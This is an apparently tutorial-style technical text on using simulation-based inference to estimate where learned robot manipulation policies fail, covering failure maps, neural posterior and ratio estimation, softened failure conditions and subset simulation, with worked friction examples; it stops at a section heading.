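# Simulation-based inference for estimating where learned robot policies fail

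## Policies, simulators and what is meant by a failure region

A learned robot policy is a program, nearly always a neural network, that turns a robot's observations into actions and is trained on data instead of following hand-written rules. Such policies work under some conditions and fail under others. For example, a gripper that lifts a dry wooden block may drop a wet plastic one, and moving a camera a few centimetres can make a robot fail a task it could do before. Engineers want to know when a policy will fail before they deploy it, but testing every condition on hardware would take too long and damage too much equipment. So they run the policy many times in a simulator and use the successes and failures to estimate the conditions under which it fails.

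Simulation-based inference, often called likelihood-free inference, is a family of statistical methods for this kind of estimate. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025) explain the idea with a thrown ball in *Simulation-Based Inference*. Their simulator takes a throwing angle, adds random wind and measurement error, and returns a distance. Suppose a throw measures 13 metres and we want to know which angles could have produced it. We could use Bayes' rule if we could write down the likelihood, which is the probability of each distance at each angle. Since this is impossible for most simulators, the methods rely on running the simulator instead. They draw many angles from a prior distribution (how plausible each angle was before the measurement), simulate a throw for each, and use the resulting pairs to learn the posterior distribution, which is the probability of each angle given the distance.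 For 13 metres the posterior has two peaks, because a low throw and a high throw can both land there.

If we replace the angle with the conditions of a robot task, and the distance with the outcome "the robot failed", the same method gives a distribution over the conditions that lead to failure. Whether an engineer should trust that distribution depends on how well the simulator matches the real robot and how many runs the estimate uses.

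### A pick-and-place task

*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli et al., 2026) uses a simulated task in which a robot arm with seven joints and a gripper must put a banana in a bowl. One camera is mounted on the arm's wrist and another is separate from the arm. At each step, the policy receives the camera images and a written instruction, and it returns seven joint positions and a command to open or close the gripper. The simulator then computes how the arm and objects move and renders the next images. This cycle repeats until the task ends. One complete run is called a rollout.

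Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, write the cycle as two equations. If x is the state of the simulated world at step t, o the observation and π the policy, then

o(t) = R(x(t)) and x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(o(t))),

where R is the renderer that draws the images and f is the physics. Both depend on the environment parameters θ, the numbers that fix a rollout's conditions: where the banana starts, how slippery it is, where the cameras point, how bright the room is. (The field has no settled notation. Dawson and colleagues write φ for these numbers and keep θ for the policy's own weights.)

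The engineer chooses how many parameters to vary. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026), a preprint from the company AgentAI, varies eight for a pick-and-place task. They include a friction coefficient from 0.05 to 1.2, a mass from 50 grams to 2 kilograms, the object's size and shape, and the number of obstacles nearby. The main experiments test a scripted controller, so we can't infer from their failure counts how learned policies behave, but the same parameters would also suit tests of learned policies.

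Researchers must also decide what counts as failure. Yang and colleagues judge the final state of the world, so a rollout in which the arm first handles the wrong object can still count as a success. Kim requires the object to be at rest within 3 centimetres of its target inside 15 seconds, and treats any contact between the robot and another object as a failure. The same motion could therefore pass one test and fail the other. A yes-or-no result also discards information, since a banana that lands on the rim of the bowl scores zero, just like one that never leaves the table. Many methods therefore use a failure margin, a graded score of how close a rollout came to failing.

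### Four quantities and the rule that connects them

Write F for the event that a rollout fails. The failure map, p(F|θ), is the probability of failure at each setting of the environment parameters. The operating distribution, p(θ), describes how often each setting is expected to occur where the robot will work, and it plays the part of the prior. Averaging the failure map over the operating distribution gives the failure rate:

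p(F) = ∫ p(F|θ) p(θ) dθ.

The failure distribution, p(θ|F), is the distribution of conditions among the rollouts that fail. Bayes' rule ties the four together:

p(θ|F) = p(F|θ) p(θ) / p(F).

A condition therefore has a large share of the failures if the policy does badly there, the condition is common, or both. Drawing conditions from the operating distribution, running the policy and keeping only the failing rollouts gives samples from the failure distribution. But failures may be few, and the theory of simulation-based inference is largely about learning more from them, often with a neural network that learns the posterior from simulated pairs.

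A failure region is the set of conditions where the failure map exceeds a chosen threshold. Kim draws the boundary where the controller succeeds half the time and fits the friction there as (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m), where m is the object's mass in kilograms. At that boundary, friction is about 0.41 for a 50-gram object and 0.82 for a 1-kilogram object. The fit is loose, as the underlying model assigns the higher risk to the failing rollout in 78% of random pairs of one failure and one success. Still, it shows why listing a separate safe range for each parameter can mislead, since the safe range for one parameter may depend on the value of another.

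The failure map takes values between 0 and 1 because θ rarely contains everything that affects whether the policy fails. Dawson and colleagues assume that θ contains every source of randomness, including sensor noise, so each setting either fails or does not. If θ contains only friction, the banana's position, the lighting and any randomness inside the policy still vary between rollouts, and the map gives the fraction of rollouts that fail at each friction value, averaged over that variation. Two teams that choose different parameters can therefore draw different failure maps for the same policy and both be correct.

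### A worked example with friction

Let θ be friction alone, with an operating distribution that is uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose the policy fails with probability 0.9 when friction is below 0.1 and with probability 0.02 everywhere else. The failure rate is

p(F) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.09 + 0.018 = 0.108.

Slippery objects contribute 0.09 of that 0.108, so 83% of the failures lie below 0.1. The failure distribution has a density of 0.9/0.108 = 8.33 below 0.1 and 0.02/0.108 = 0.185 above it. A thousand rollouts would produce about 108 failures on average, 90 of them with slippery objects.

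Bayes' rule also recovers the failure map from the failure distribution. The map equals the failure distribution times the failure rate, divided by the operating distribution, whose density here is 1. That gives 8.33 × 0.108 = 0.9 on the slippery side and 0.185 × 0.108 = 0.02 on the other.

This recovery also requires the failure rate. Suppose a better policy fails with probability 0.45 below 0.1 and 0.01 elsewhere. Its failure rate is 0.054, half that of the first policy, but its failure distribution is identical because the two probabilities are still in the ratio 45 to 1. The failure distribution gives only an upper bound on the failure rate. Since no failure probability can exceed 1, a density of 8.33 means the rate is at most 1/8.33, or 0.12. An engineer who receives a plot of where failures cluster, without the number of rollouts that produced them, therefore cannot tell a good policy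 from a poor one.

The failure distribution also moves when the operating distribution does. Keep the original policy and change only how often slippery objects turn up, with friction still uniform within each side:

| Share of objects with friction below 0.1 | Failure rate | Share of failures below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.029 | 31% |
| 10% | 0.108 | 83% |
| 50% | 0.460 | 98% |

The failure map and the failure region at a threshold of one half are the same in every row. But in a warehouse where slippery objects are rare, more than two thirds of failures involve ordinary objects.

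Kim's experiments show this effect. The scripted controller on a Franka arm failed in 6,668 of 10,000 rollouts spread across the whole parameter space. The same controller failed in 3,615 of another 10,000 rollouts drawn from narrower ranges, where success and failure were more evenly matched. Kim also reports a pooled success rate of 48.6% for the two batches, but this rate depends on how the parameters were sampled and doesn't estimate how often the controller would succeed in any particular workplace.

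Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, suggest either estimating the operating distribution from historical data or constructing it from the system's intended operating limits. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) assumes that the robot's environments come from a distribution the engineer cannot access directly. Yang and colleagues use a uniform prior to avoid favouring any region. A uniform prior still depends on the choice of scale. Kim samples friction uniformly on a logarithmic scale, which places 56% of the rollouts below 0.3, whereas a linear scale over the same range would place 22% there. Because the failure distribution depends on the assumptions in the operating distribution, a team that is unsure of those assumptions does better to publish the failure map, or enough information to recover it.

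### Two posteriors under one name

Robotics papers use "simulation-based inference" for two different calculations, which are easy to confuse because their equations look so similar.

In the more common usage of "simulation-based inference", the unknowns are the simulator's settings and the evidence is a recording of a real robot. Ramos, Possas and Fox (2019), in *BayesSim*, start with a prior over quantities such as friction and mass, simulate many trajectories, and compute a posterior over the settings that could have produced the physical robot's trajectory. They then train a policy across the range of settings that the posterior allows. Yu and Liu (2026), in *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation*, apply the idea to a wheeled robot with a broken axle. Using data from a run on snow, their method inferred an average friction of 0.4 at all four wheels and a damping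 of zero at the broken one, which fits a wheel spinning freely. *Posterior-driven Heuristic Support Adaptation in a Probabilistic Treatment of Real2Sim2Real* (2025) does something similar for deformable linear objects, such as ropes and cables. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review, also uses the term in this sense.

The failure distribution instead describes which rollout conditions are likely, given that the policy failed. Estimating it requires no real recording. Yang and colleagues do a similar calculation but condition on success, inferring which camera and object positions go with a completed task. Fabio Ramos is an author of both *BayesSim* and *RoboLab*, and both train a network on simulated pairs to output the posterior directly, so the shared name is not a coincidence.

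Conditioning on failure shows where a policy fails more clearly than conditioning on success does. In the friction example, 1.1% of the successful rollouts have friction below 0.1, and the rest spread evenly over the remaining range. A plot of the successes is therefore nearly flat, with a dip at the low end. A plot of the failures has a tall spike there, and it also shows the 17% of failures that happen with ordinary objects.

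A posterior over simulator settings, inferred from real data, can serve as the operating distribution in a failure study. If measurements put the friction of the objects near 0.4, with almost no probability below 0.1, the example policy has a failure rate of about 0.02 in that workplace. The study should use the whole posterior, not just the best-fit setting. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* notes that many different settings may generate the same trajectory, and Yu and Liu argue that a single best-fit setting overfits when real data are scarce and the simulator is imperfect. A study that used only the best fit might set friction at 0.15 and ignore a fair chance that it is 0.08.

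### Why the worst case is not enough

Much of the literature on testing autonomous systems aims for something more modest than estimating a distribution. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, sort the work into finding any disturbance that makes the system fail (falsification), finding the most likely such disturbance, and estimating the probability of failure. Falsification is useful because one counterexample refutes a claim that a system is safe, and finding one requires no operating distribution.

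A single failure is a poor description of a policy's weaknesses. Under the uniform operating distribution of the friction example, every friction value is equally likely, so a search for the most likely failure may return one at 0.6, where the policy fails once in fifty tries. A search for the value with the highest failure probability would do better, returning one below 0.1. But in the warehouse where only 1% of objects are slippery, an engineer who relied on that result would be working on only 31% of the failures.

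*Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) defines the failure distribution as the distribution of trajectories conditional on failure, and gives a still simpler example. A quantity follows a standard normal distribution, and the system fails whenever that quantity is above 5 or below −5. The failures form two equally likely clusters. A method that climbs towards the most likely failure stops at one cluster and never reports the other.

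The shortfall grows when the failures are used to retrain the policy. Dawson and colleagues point out that retraining on a narrow set of counterexamples fits the policy to those cases and can leave it less robust overall. In one of Dawson and Fan's test problems, a robot arm must push an object aside without knocking it over. The seven unknowns are the object's friction and inertia and the measurement noise. With that many unknowns, the arm may topple the object in several unrelated ways, and repairing the policy requires examples of each.

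Samplers often soften the target to make the search easier. Dawson and colleagues draw from a distribution proportional to p(θ) exp(−[J* − J(θ)]₊), where J is a cost that rises as a rollout goes worse, J* is the cost at which it counts as a failure, and the bracket is close to zero once J is at or above J*. This formula gives near misses some weight, whereas the exact definition gives them none, so they call it a pseudo-posterior. It works well for finding failures, but shares like the 83% above would be wrong if computed from it without correcting for the softening.

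### Calibration

An estimated failure distribution can be checked against new rollouts. Suppose an estimate for the friction example places 90% of the failures at frictions below 0.2. To test it, an engineer draws fresh conditions from the operating distribution, runs the policy and counts the share of failures that occur below 0.2. If the true share is 85%, the estimate is slightly overconfident. The share of failures that such regions actually contain is their coverage, and an estimate is calibrated when the stated and actual shares agree at every level, such as 50%, 90% and 99%. (Yu and Liu, like many roboticists, use "calibration" to mean tuning a simulator to real data.) The test should count only failures. An estimator that ignored the outcome and always returned the uniform operating distribution would pass a test on all rollouts, because its 90% region from 0.1 to 1 contains 90% of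 them, but that region contains only 17% of the failures. The fresh rollouts also come from the same simulator as the estimate, so even perfect coverage is no evidence about misspecification, a mismatch between the simulator and the real process that no parameter setting removes. If the simulated gripper never slips in the way the real one does, an estimate can be exactly calibrated in simulation and still be wrong about where the real robot fails.

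## Theory: estimating where failures lie from rollouts alone

A robot simulator can produce outcomes but gives no formula for the likelihood, p(x|θ), that Bayes' rule requires. The methods below work without that formula, and several of them reduce to standard statistical tools when the outcome is only success or failure.

### Why the likelihood is unavailable

Two rollouts of the banana task can end differently even with the same friction, camera poses and lighting. The simulator may add sensor noise, and many neural policies draw random numbers each time they choose an action. Call all of these random draws z. Cranmer, Brehmer and Louppe (2019), in *The frontier of simulation-based inference*, write the likelihood as an integral over every value the draws could take:

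p(x|θ) = ∫ p(x, z|θ) dz.

In a rollout of several hundred steps, z may contain thousands of numbers, and each passes through a neural network and a physics engine before it affects the outcome. A small change in one draw can decide whether the fingers touch the banana. Nobody can solve the integral over z on paper, and it has too many dimensions for a numerical grid. Deistler and colleagues point out that the thrown ball is an exception, because one could integrate over the wind.

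When a rollout can only succeed or fail, the likelihood of failure at any one setting is a single number that repeated rollouts can estimate. For a policy that succeeds about half the time, Yang and colleagues put the 95% error at roughly 30 percentage points either way after 10 rollouts and 10 points after 100. But there are too many settings to estimate each one separately. A grid with ten values for each of eight parameters has 100 million points, and 100 rollouts at each would make 10 billion. A practical method has to use rollouts at one setting to learn about nearby settings, or avoid estimating the likelihood altogether.

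### Rejection sampling

Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) takes the second route. Chiachio, Beck and colleagues (2014), in *Approximate Bayesian Computation by Subset Simulation*, give the standard version, which repeats three steps:

1. Draw a setting θ from the prior.
2. Run the simulator at θ to get an outcome x.
3. Keep θ if x lies within a tolerance ε of the observed outcome, and discard it otherwise.

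This method needs no training or loss function, and it outputs a list of settings. Each setting appears in the list in proportion to p(θ) times its chance of producing a match. If only exact matches count, that product is the prior times the likelihood, so the list is a sample from the posterior.

Exact matches never happen with continuous outcomes, so the user has to accept a range, such as any simulated throw that lands between 12.5 and 13.5 metres instead of exactly 13. A wide tolerance keeps more samples but gives a broader posterior than the true one, and an unlimited tolerance returns the prior. When the outcome is a whole trajectory, even rough matches are rare, so users compare a few summary numbers instead, which loses information.

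None of this applies when the only outcomes are success and failure. Chiachio and colleagues note that exact matching is feasible when the number of possible outcomes is finite, and here there are two. Keeping only the failing rollouts, as described in the previous section, is therefore rejection ABC with a tolerance of zero, and its samples are exact. The share of rollouts kept also estimates the failure rate.

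The method needs 1/p(F) rollouts per sample on average, which is about 9 in the friction example, where the failure rate is 0.108, but 10,000 for a policy that fails once in 10,000 tries. It also discards every success, and it returns points, although an engineer may want a density. Its only error comes from the finite number of samples, so it is the natural reference for checking the other methods when failures are common enough.

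### What a network can learn instead

Neural methods train on all the simulated pairs (θ, x). They differ in which part of Bayes' rule the network approximates.

| Method | What is trained | Loss, averaged over simulated pairs | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural posterior estimation (NPE) | A density over conditions, q(θ\|x) | −log q(θ\|x) | The posterior, ready to sample |
| Neural likelihood estimation (NLE) | A density over outcomes, q(x\|θ) | −log q(x\|θ) | The likelihood, to be multiplied by the prior |
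| Neural ratio estimation (NRE) | A classifier, d(θ, x) | −log d(θ, x) − log(1 − d(θ′, x)), with θ′ an unrelated draw from the prior | The ratio p(x\|θ)/p(x), to be multiplied by the prior |

The NPE network takes an outcome and returns the numbers that define a density over θ. *Fast ε-free Inference of Simulation Models with Bayesian Conditional Density Estimation* (Papamakarios and Murray, 2016) used a mixture of Gaussians, and the network computed the weight, mean and covariance of each. Normalizing flows, now a popular choice, start from one Gaussian and apply a chain of invertible transformations to it.

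It is not obvious that the NPE loss leads to the posterior, since nobody ever shows the network a posterior. The proof is short. The pairs come from p(θ)p(x|θ), which equals p(x)p(θ|x), so with unlimited data the average loss is

L = −E[log q(θ|x)].

Adding and subtracting log p(θ|x) gives

L = E[log (p(θ|x) / q(θ|x))] − E[log p(θ|x)].

The last term does not involve q, so training can't change it. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the posterior to q, averaged over outcomes. Because the logarithm is concave, for any fixed x

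∫ p(θ|x) log (q(θ|x) / p(θ|x)) dθ ≤ log ∫ q(θ|x) dθ = log 1 = 0.

The KL divergence is the left-hand side with its sign reversed, so it is never negative and equals zero only when q and the posterior agree. The loss is therefore lowest when q(θ|x) = p(θ|x) for every outcome the simulator can produce. Papamakarios and Murray prove this in the limit of infinitely many pairs, assuming the network can represent the posterior. If the rollouts come from a proposal other than the prior, the learned density needs a correction.

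In the friction example, suppose q can only spread a share m of the failures evenly below 0.1 and the rest evenly above. At m = 0.1, q is the operating distribution and the average loss over failures is 0. The loss falls to −1.24 at m = 0.5, reaches its minimum of −1.49 at the true share, m = 0.83, and rises to −1.39 at m = 0.95.

A density family that is too simple can give a badly misleading answer. The system from the previous section fails when a standard normal quantity is above 5 or below −5. The best single-Gaussian fit to its failures under this loss matches their mean and variance, so it is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of about 5.2. It peaks where the system is safest and puts two thirds of its probability between −5 and 5, where the system never fails. More rollouts would not help, because a single Gaussian cannot have two peaks.

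NLE learns the likelihood, which is the density of the data given the parameters. *Sequential Neural Likelihood* (2018) trains a flow to estimate it and concentrates simulations where the posterior is high. The same KL argument applies with θ and x swapped. The user then multiplies the estimated likelihood by the prior and samples from the resulting posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits settings in proportion to their probability. This step needs no further rollouts, but it can miss a cluster if the walk never reaches it.

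NRE avoids densities altogether. Hermans, Begy and Louppe (2019), in *Likelihood-free MCMC with Amortized Approximate Ratio Estimators*, train a classifier to tell genuine pairs, in which x came from a run at θ, from shuffled pairs, in which x came from a run at some other setting. At any given point, let a be the density of genuine pairs and b the density of shuffled ones. The expected loss there is −a log d − b log(1 − d), which is lowest at d = a/(a + b). Since a = p(θ)p(x|θ) and b = p(θ)p(x),

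d / (1 − d) = a / b = p(x|θ) / p(x).

Multiplying this ratio by the prior gives the posterior. An earlier version compared each setting with one fixed reference setting. Hermans and colleagues found that this gave poor results when neither setting could produce the observed data, because the classifier had not been trained on such data and could return anything. Shuffled pairs avoid this problem because they cover every outcome that the genuine pairs do.

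Researchers still use ratio estimation. *Amortized ratio-estimation importance sampling and localized simulation-based calibration for intractable likelihoods* (2026) trains one classifier over a region of parameters and reuses it for many candidate settings in that region. An older method, linear LFIRE, fits a separate classifier at each setting and needs repeated simulations each time, which would be very slow with robot rollouts.

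### When the only outcome is success or failure

Let x be either F, for failure, or S, for success. The NPE network then has a single bit as input and only two densities to learn, q(θ|F) and q(θ|S). Its loss splits into two sums:

L = −(1/N) [Σ over failures log q(θᵢ|F) + Σ over successes log q(θᵢ|S)].

Unless the two densities share network weights, the successes have no effect on the failure density. With 1,000 rollouts of the friction example, NPE amounts to rejection sampling followed by fitting a smooth curve to the 108 or so failures. NPE's ability to handle any new observation immediately after training, one of its main attractions, helps little when only two observations are possible.

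Yang and colleagues work in this setting and condition on success. Their version also handles discrete parameters such as the table's material. It learns a probability for each material, then a density over the continuous parameters given the material.

Two separately fitted densities may also contradict the operating distribution. Bayes' rule requires that

p(F) q(θ|F) + (1 − p(F)) q(θ|S) = p(θ),

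but nothing in the loss enforces this. Suppose the fitted failure density below 0.1 came out at 10 instead of 8.33. Multiplying by the failure rate of 0.108 to recover the failure map would give a failure probability of 1.08.

The other two methods simplify further. In NLE, the density over outcomes becomes one number at each setting, the estimated probability of failure c(θ). The loss is −log c(θ) for a rollout that fails and −log(1 − c(θ)) for one that succeeds. This is the standard loss for training a classifier, so NLE with a yes-or-no outcome fits the failure map by training a classifier on the rollouts.

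NRE gives nearly the same result. For x = F, its ratio is p(F|θ)/p(F), the failure probability at θ relative to the average, and multiplying it by the failure rate p(F) gives the failure map. An ordinary classifier trained to predict failure contains the same information, and it can't return a probability above 1.

### Failure maps or failure densities?

Logistic regression is the simplest way to fit the map. It assumes

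p(F|θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b·θ))),

where a is a number and b holds one coefficient per parameter. Engineers can add terms for curvature or for interactions. Kim's boundary between friction and mass, for instance, has the form that such a model gives when its inputs include friction times mass. Without extra terms the model allows only one straight boundary, so it cannot describe a policy that fails when an object is too close and also when it is too far away.

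A Gaussian process is more flexible. It assumes that the failure map, or a failure margin, varies smoothly with θ, and gives a best estimate with an error bar at each setting. The error bar is wide where no rollout has been run nearby, and it depends on the smoothness assumption. The standard calculation takes about eight times as much computation when the number of rollouts doubles, and the smoothness assumption becomes less informative about untested settings as the number of parameters grows.

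For a yes-or-no outcome and a few parameters, fitting the map is the better starting point. It uses the successes as well as the failures, and an engineer can apply it to a new operating distribution without retraining, provided the rollouts covered the conditions that matter there. The engineer can also sample from the failure distribution without more rollouts, by drawing settings from p(θ) and keeping each with probability c(θ). Cranmer and colleagues make the related point that, in simulation-based inference generally, learning a ratio through a classifier is often easier than learning a density.

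Density estimation becomes worth the extra effort when many parameters interact and failures occupy a small region of the space. Suppose a policy always fails in 0.01% of the operating distribution and never fails elsewhere. A classifier that gives a failure probability of 0.5 inside that region and 0.00005 outside it gets the overall failure rate right, and its error outside the region would be too small to see on a plot. But half of the failure distribution computed from it would lie where the policy never fails. A density fitted directly to the failures avoids this error, provided there are enough failures to fit. It can also produce samples directly, whereas drawing from p(θ) and filtering would take about 10,000 draws per sample.

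The existence of several failure types is a weaker reason to estimate a density. If the simulator labels each rollout as a drop, a collision or a timeout, a multiclass classifier can fit a map for each type. A density is more useful when nobody has defined the types in advance, because separate peaks may reveal them.

NPE is most useful when the outcome is detailed, such as the banana's final position, the forces on the gripper or the whole trajectory. An engineer could then look for the conditions that lead to a drop 20 centimetres short of the bowl. A yes-or-no classifier has no label for that event, and rejection ABC would need a tolerance and would discard nearly every rollout. A trained NPE network can estimate the conditions for this and thousands of similar outcomes without more simulation.

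### The spread of failures is not an error bar

The 95% interval often plotted with a failure distribution describes how varied the failures are, though it is easy to mistake for a margin of error. In the friction example, the middle 95% of failures occur at friction values between 0.003 and 0.865. This interval would stay the same after a million rollouts, because the policy drops ordinary objects once in fifty tries. It is also much wider than the failure region at a threshold of one half, which runs from 0 to 0.1.

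More rollouts do shrink the error in the estimates themselves. With simple counting, the expected figures are:

| Rollouts | Middle 95% of failures | 95% error in the failure rate of 0.108 | 95% error in the 83% share below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.003 to 0.865 | ±0.019 | ±7 points |
| 10,000 | 0.003 to 0.865 | ±0.006 | ±2.2 points |
| 100,000 | 0.003 to 0.865 | ±0.002 | ±0.7 points |

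The confusion is natural because the posterior does narrow with data in the more common use of simulation-based inference. If an engineer records the same real robot repeatedly to infer one unknown friction value, each recording is further evidence about that value, and the likelihoods multiply. Failing rollouts don't share a single value of θ, so multiplying their likelihoods would instead estimate which single setting would make the policy fail n times in a row. The resulting distribution would be proportional to p(θ)p(F|θ)ⁿ for n failures. With just two, the share below 0.1 would rise from 83% to 99.6%, and with more the distribution would concentrate on the worst conditions.

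Yang and colleagues compute their 95% interval from 5,000 samples drawn from the trained network. Drawing five million would smooth the plot but would not correct errors in the network, which depend on the rollouts used to train it. By contrast, their error bars on success rates, quoted earlier, shrink with more rollouts.

Measuring the error of a neural density is harder than measuring the error of a count. Delaunoy, de la Brassinne Bonardeaux and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Budget Simulation-Based Inference with Bayesian Neural Networks*, point out that many networks can fit a small training set equally well and still disagree on new data. A Bayesian neural network therefore keeps a distribution over its weights and averages the resulting posteriors. Training several networks separately, as an ensemble, approximates this with less computation. But the average is a single density that mixes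 the spread of failures with the disagreement between networks. An engineer can get an error bar by computing the quantity of interest from each network and comparing the results. If five networks put the share of failures below 0.1 at 70%, 78%, 83%, 88% and 91%, that range is a much better measure of the estimate's reliability than the width of any one density.

Delaunoy and colleagues choose the distribution over neural network weights so that the average posterior equals the prior before any training. They prove that this starting point is calibrated, and report good calibration on benchmarks with as few as about ten simulations. But the guarantee averages over all outcomes. As the previous section explained, an estimator that returns the operating distribution can pass such a test while missing most of the failures, so the guarantee is of little use when failures are rare. *Towards Reliable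 Simulation-based Inference* (2026) adds that Bayesian neural networks may need orders of magnitude more simulations to match the predictive power of NPE, and that they can still be overconfident.

### Softening the failure condition

A failure margin gives a search algorithm a direction to follow, because it shows which of two successful rollouts came closer to failing. For a rollout with cost J and a failure threshold J*, the softened condition that Dawson and colleagues use in RADIUM gives the weight

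exp(−[J* − J]₊).

If the bracket means "the larger of J* − J and zero", every failure has weight 1 and a near miss has a weight that shrinks as its gap to failure grows. A success one unit short of the threshold has weight 0.37, and one five units short has weight 0.007. The weight therefore rises steadily towards failure, and a sampler can follow it. (Dawson and colleagues call the bracket an exponential linear unit. In its usual form this function drops towards −1 beyond the threshold, so the most severe failures would have weights up to 2.7.)

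Softening works much like the tolerance in ABC. An engineer could apply it by keeping every failure and keeping each success with probability exp(−gap). The kept rollouts then include near misses as well as failures, so their distribution is biased towards common conditions in which the policy nearly fails.

The size of the bias depends on the gap and on the failure rate. Suppose every successful rollout in the friction example falls short of failure by the same gap. The last column shows a policy that fails once in 10,000 tries:

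| Gap between success and failure | Share of kept rollouts with friction below 0.1 (true share of failures: 83%) | Real failures among kept rollouts | Real failures if the policy fails once in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 25% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 59% | 71% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 79% | 95% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 83% | over 99.9% | 69% |

With a gap of 5, the softened distribution is nearly right for the original policy but almost useless for describing the rare failures, because more than 98% of its samples are successes. The units of J matter just as much, since multiplying J by ten moves the estimate from the first row to the last without any change in the robot.

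Softening can also distort the relative frequencies of failure types. Suppose a robot drops an object in 1% of rollouts and hits an obstacle in another 1%. Drops develop gradually, so another 5% of rollouts come within one unit of a drop, whereas collisions happen without near misses. Even if all those near misses have the lowest weight in that range, 0.37, drops and their near misses make up 74% of the softened distribution, although drops are only half of the actual failures. An engineer who relied on the 74% figure would put too much effort into grip and too little into avoiding obstacles.

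The bias is easy to remove if the engineer keeps each rollout's cost, J. When all failures have the same weight, discarding every sample with J below J* leaves the exact failure distribution. If severe failures have larger weights, the engineer must also count each remaining sample in inverse proportion to its weight. For the policy that fails once in 10,000 tries, with a gap of 5, about 1.5% of the softened samples remain. That is roughly 146 times the yield of sampling from the operating distribution, although a sampler such as MCMC needs extra rollouts to reach the right region, and its samples are partly redundant.

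## Theory: directing rollouts in stages towards rare failures

Rejection sampling, classifiers and neural posterior estimators all rely on observed failures, but a good policy produces few of them. Staged methods use the results of early rollouts to choose the conditions for later ones, so that more rollouts take place in conditions where the policy comes close to failing.

### The error of plain sampling

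Suppose an engineer draws N settings from the operating distribution, runs the policy once at each, and reports the share that fail. Write p for the true failure rate. A single rollout counts as 1 with probability p and as 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of p(1 − p). The average of N independent rollouts has a variance N times smaller. Dividing its standard deviation by p gives the relative error:

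√((1 − p) / (pN)).

For the friction policy, which fails in 10.8% of rollouts, the error after 1,000 rollouts is 9%. For a policy that fails once in 1,000 tries, it is 100%, and 37% of such studies would produce no failures. Cutting the error to 10% takes about 100,000 rollouts. Bect, Li and Vazquez (2016) calculate in *Bayesian subset simulation* that this would take almost two years of computing at ten minutes per run. Parallel simulators shorten the wait but don't reduce the number of rollouts needed, which grows in proportion to 1/p.

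A major advantage of plain sampling is that the number of environment parameters does not appear in the formula, so the error is the same with eight parameters as with eight hundred. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, adds that engineers often use plain sampling to check other methods because it is robust.

### Subset simulation

Au and Beck introduced subset simulation in 2001 to estimate how often structures such as tall buildings and bridges would fail in earthquakes. The method replaces one rare event with a series of common ones. Let J be a rollout's cost, with failure above J*, and choose lower thresholds J₁ < J₂ < J*. Write F₁ for the event that the cost exceeds J₁, and F₂ for the event that it exceeds J₂. A rollout that exceeds a high threshold also exceeds the lower ones, so

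p(F) = p(F₁) × p(F₂|F₁) × p(F|F₂).

If each factor is 0.1, the failure rate is 0.001, but an engineer only ever has to estimate probabilities of 0.1. With 1,000 samples per level, the procedure that Zuev describes runs as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 settings from the operating distribution, run the policy at each, and rank the rollouts by cost.
2. Place J₁ halfway between the 100th and 101st highest costs. The estimate of p(F₁) is then 0.1 by construction.
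3. Start a Markov chain from each of the 100 survivors. At each step, propose a small change to every parameter and accept each change with probability min(1, p(new)/p(old)), where p is the operating distribution. Run the policy at the resulting setting. If the cost exceeds J₁, the chain moves there, and otherwise it repeats its current setting.
4. Take nine steps from each survivor, which brings the total back to 1,000 settings. Rank them, place J₂, and continue until at least 10% of the settings at some level are real failures.
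5. Multiply the estimated factors.

The survivors already follow the operating distribution restricted to F₁, so the chains need no warm-up period. The acceptance rule assumes that the parameters vary independently. If heavy objects also tend to be large, the engineer must first rewrite mass and size in terms of independent quantities.

The example uses 2,800 rollouts, with 1,000 at the first level and 900 at each of the other two. Bect and colleagues approximate the error when the chains mix well, meaning that their states soon depend little on where they started. Each factor then contributes (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009 to the squared relative error. The three factors together contribute 0.027, which gives a relative error of 16%. Plain sampling with 2,800 rollouts has a relative error of 60%, and would need about 37,000 rollouts to reach 16%.

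The 16% error is a best case, because ten settings descended from one survivor resemble each other, and a chain that rejects a proposal repeats its old setting exactly. If this doubled the contribution of the second and third factors, the error would be 21%, and if it multiplied them by five, 31%. Zuev explains that very small and very large proposed changes both make the problem worse, since small ones barely move the chain and large ones rarely keep the policy above the threshold. A step size at which the chain accepts 30% to 50% of its moves is a good compromise.

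In Zuev's two-dimensional test problem, the true failure probability is one in ten billion. Subset simulation estimated it at 1.58 in ten billion from 9,100 samples, while plain sampling with that many would almost certainly have found no failures. The estimate was 58% too high, nearly twice the 30% error that the best-case formula gives for that run, but one run can't show whether correlation between samples was the cause.

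The advantage of staged sampling over plain sampling grows as failures get rarer. To estimate a failure probability of 0.001 with 10% error, staged sampling needs 7,560 rollouts by the best-case formula, while plain sampling needs about 100,000. For a probability of one in a million, Bect and colleagues give figures of 29,700 and 100 million. But when a policy fails in more than a tenth of rollouts, as the friction policy does, the algorithm stops after its first batch and is identical to plain sampling.

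Subset simulation also produces samples from the failure distribution. In the worked example, the last level contains about 100 failures, whereas 2,800 plain rollouts would give about three. These failures are not independent, so error bars on quantities such as the share involving slippery objects should allow for this dependence.

Thousands of rollouts may still be too many, so Bect and colleagues combine the method with a Gaussian process fitted to the cost. They use the fitted model to guide the search and choose the settings at which to run the real simulator. They report needing far fewer simulator runs in their numerical experiments, but this reduction depends on the cost varying smoothly with the parameters.

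### Choosing a cost that can rank successes

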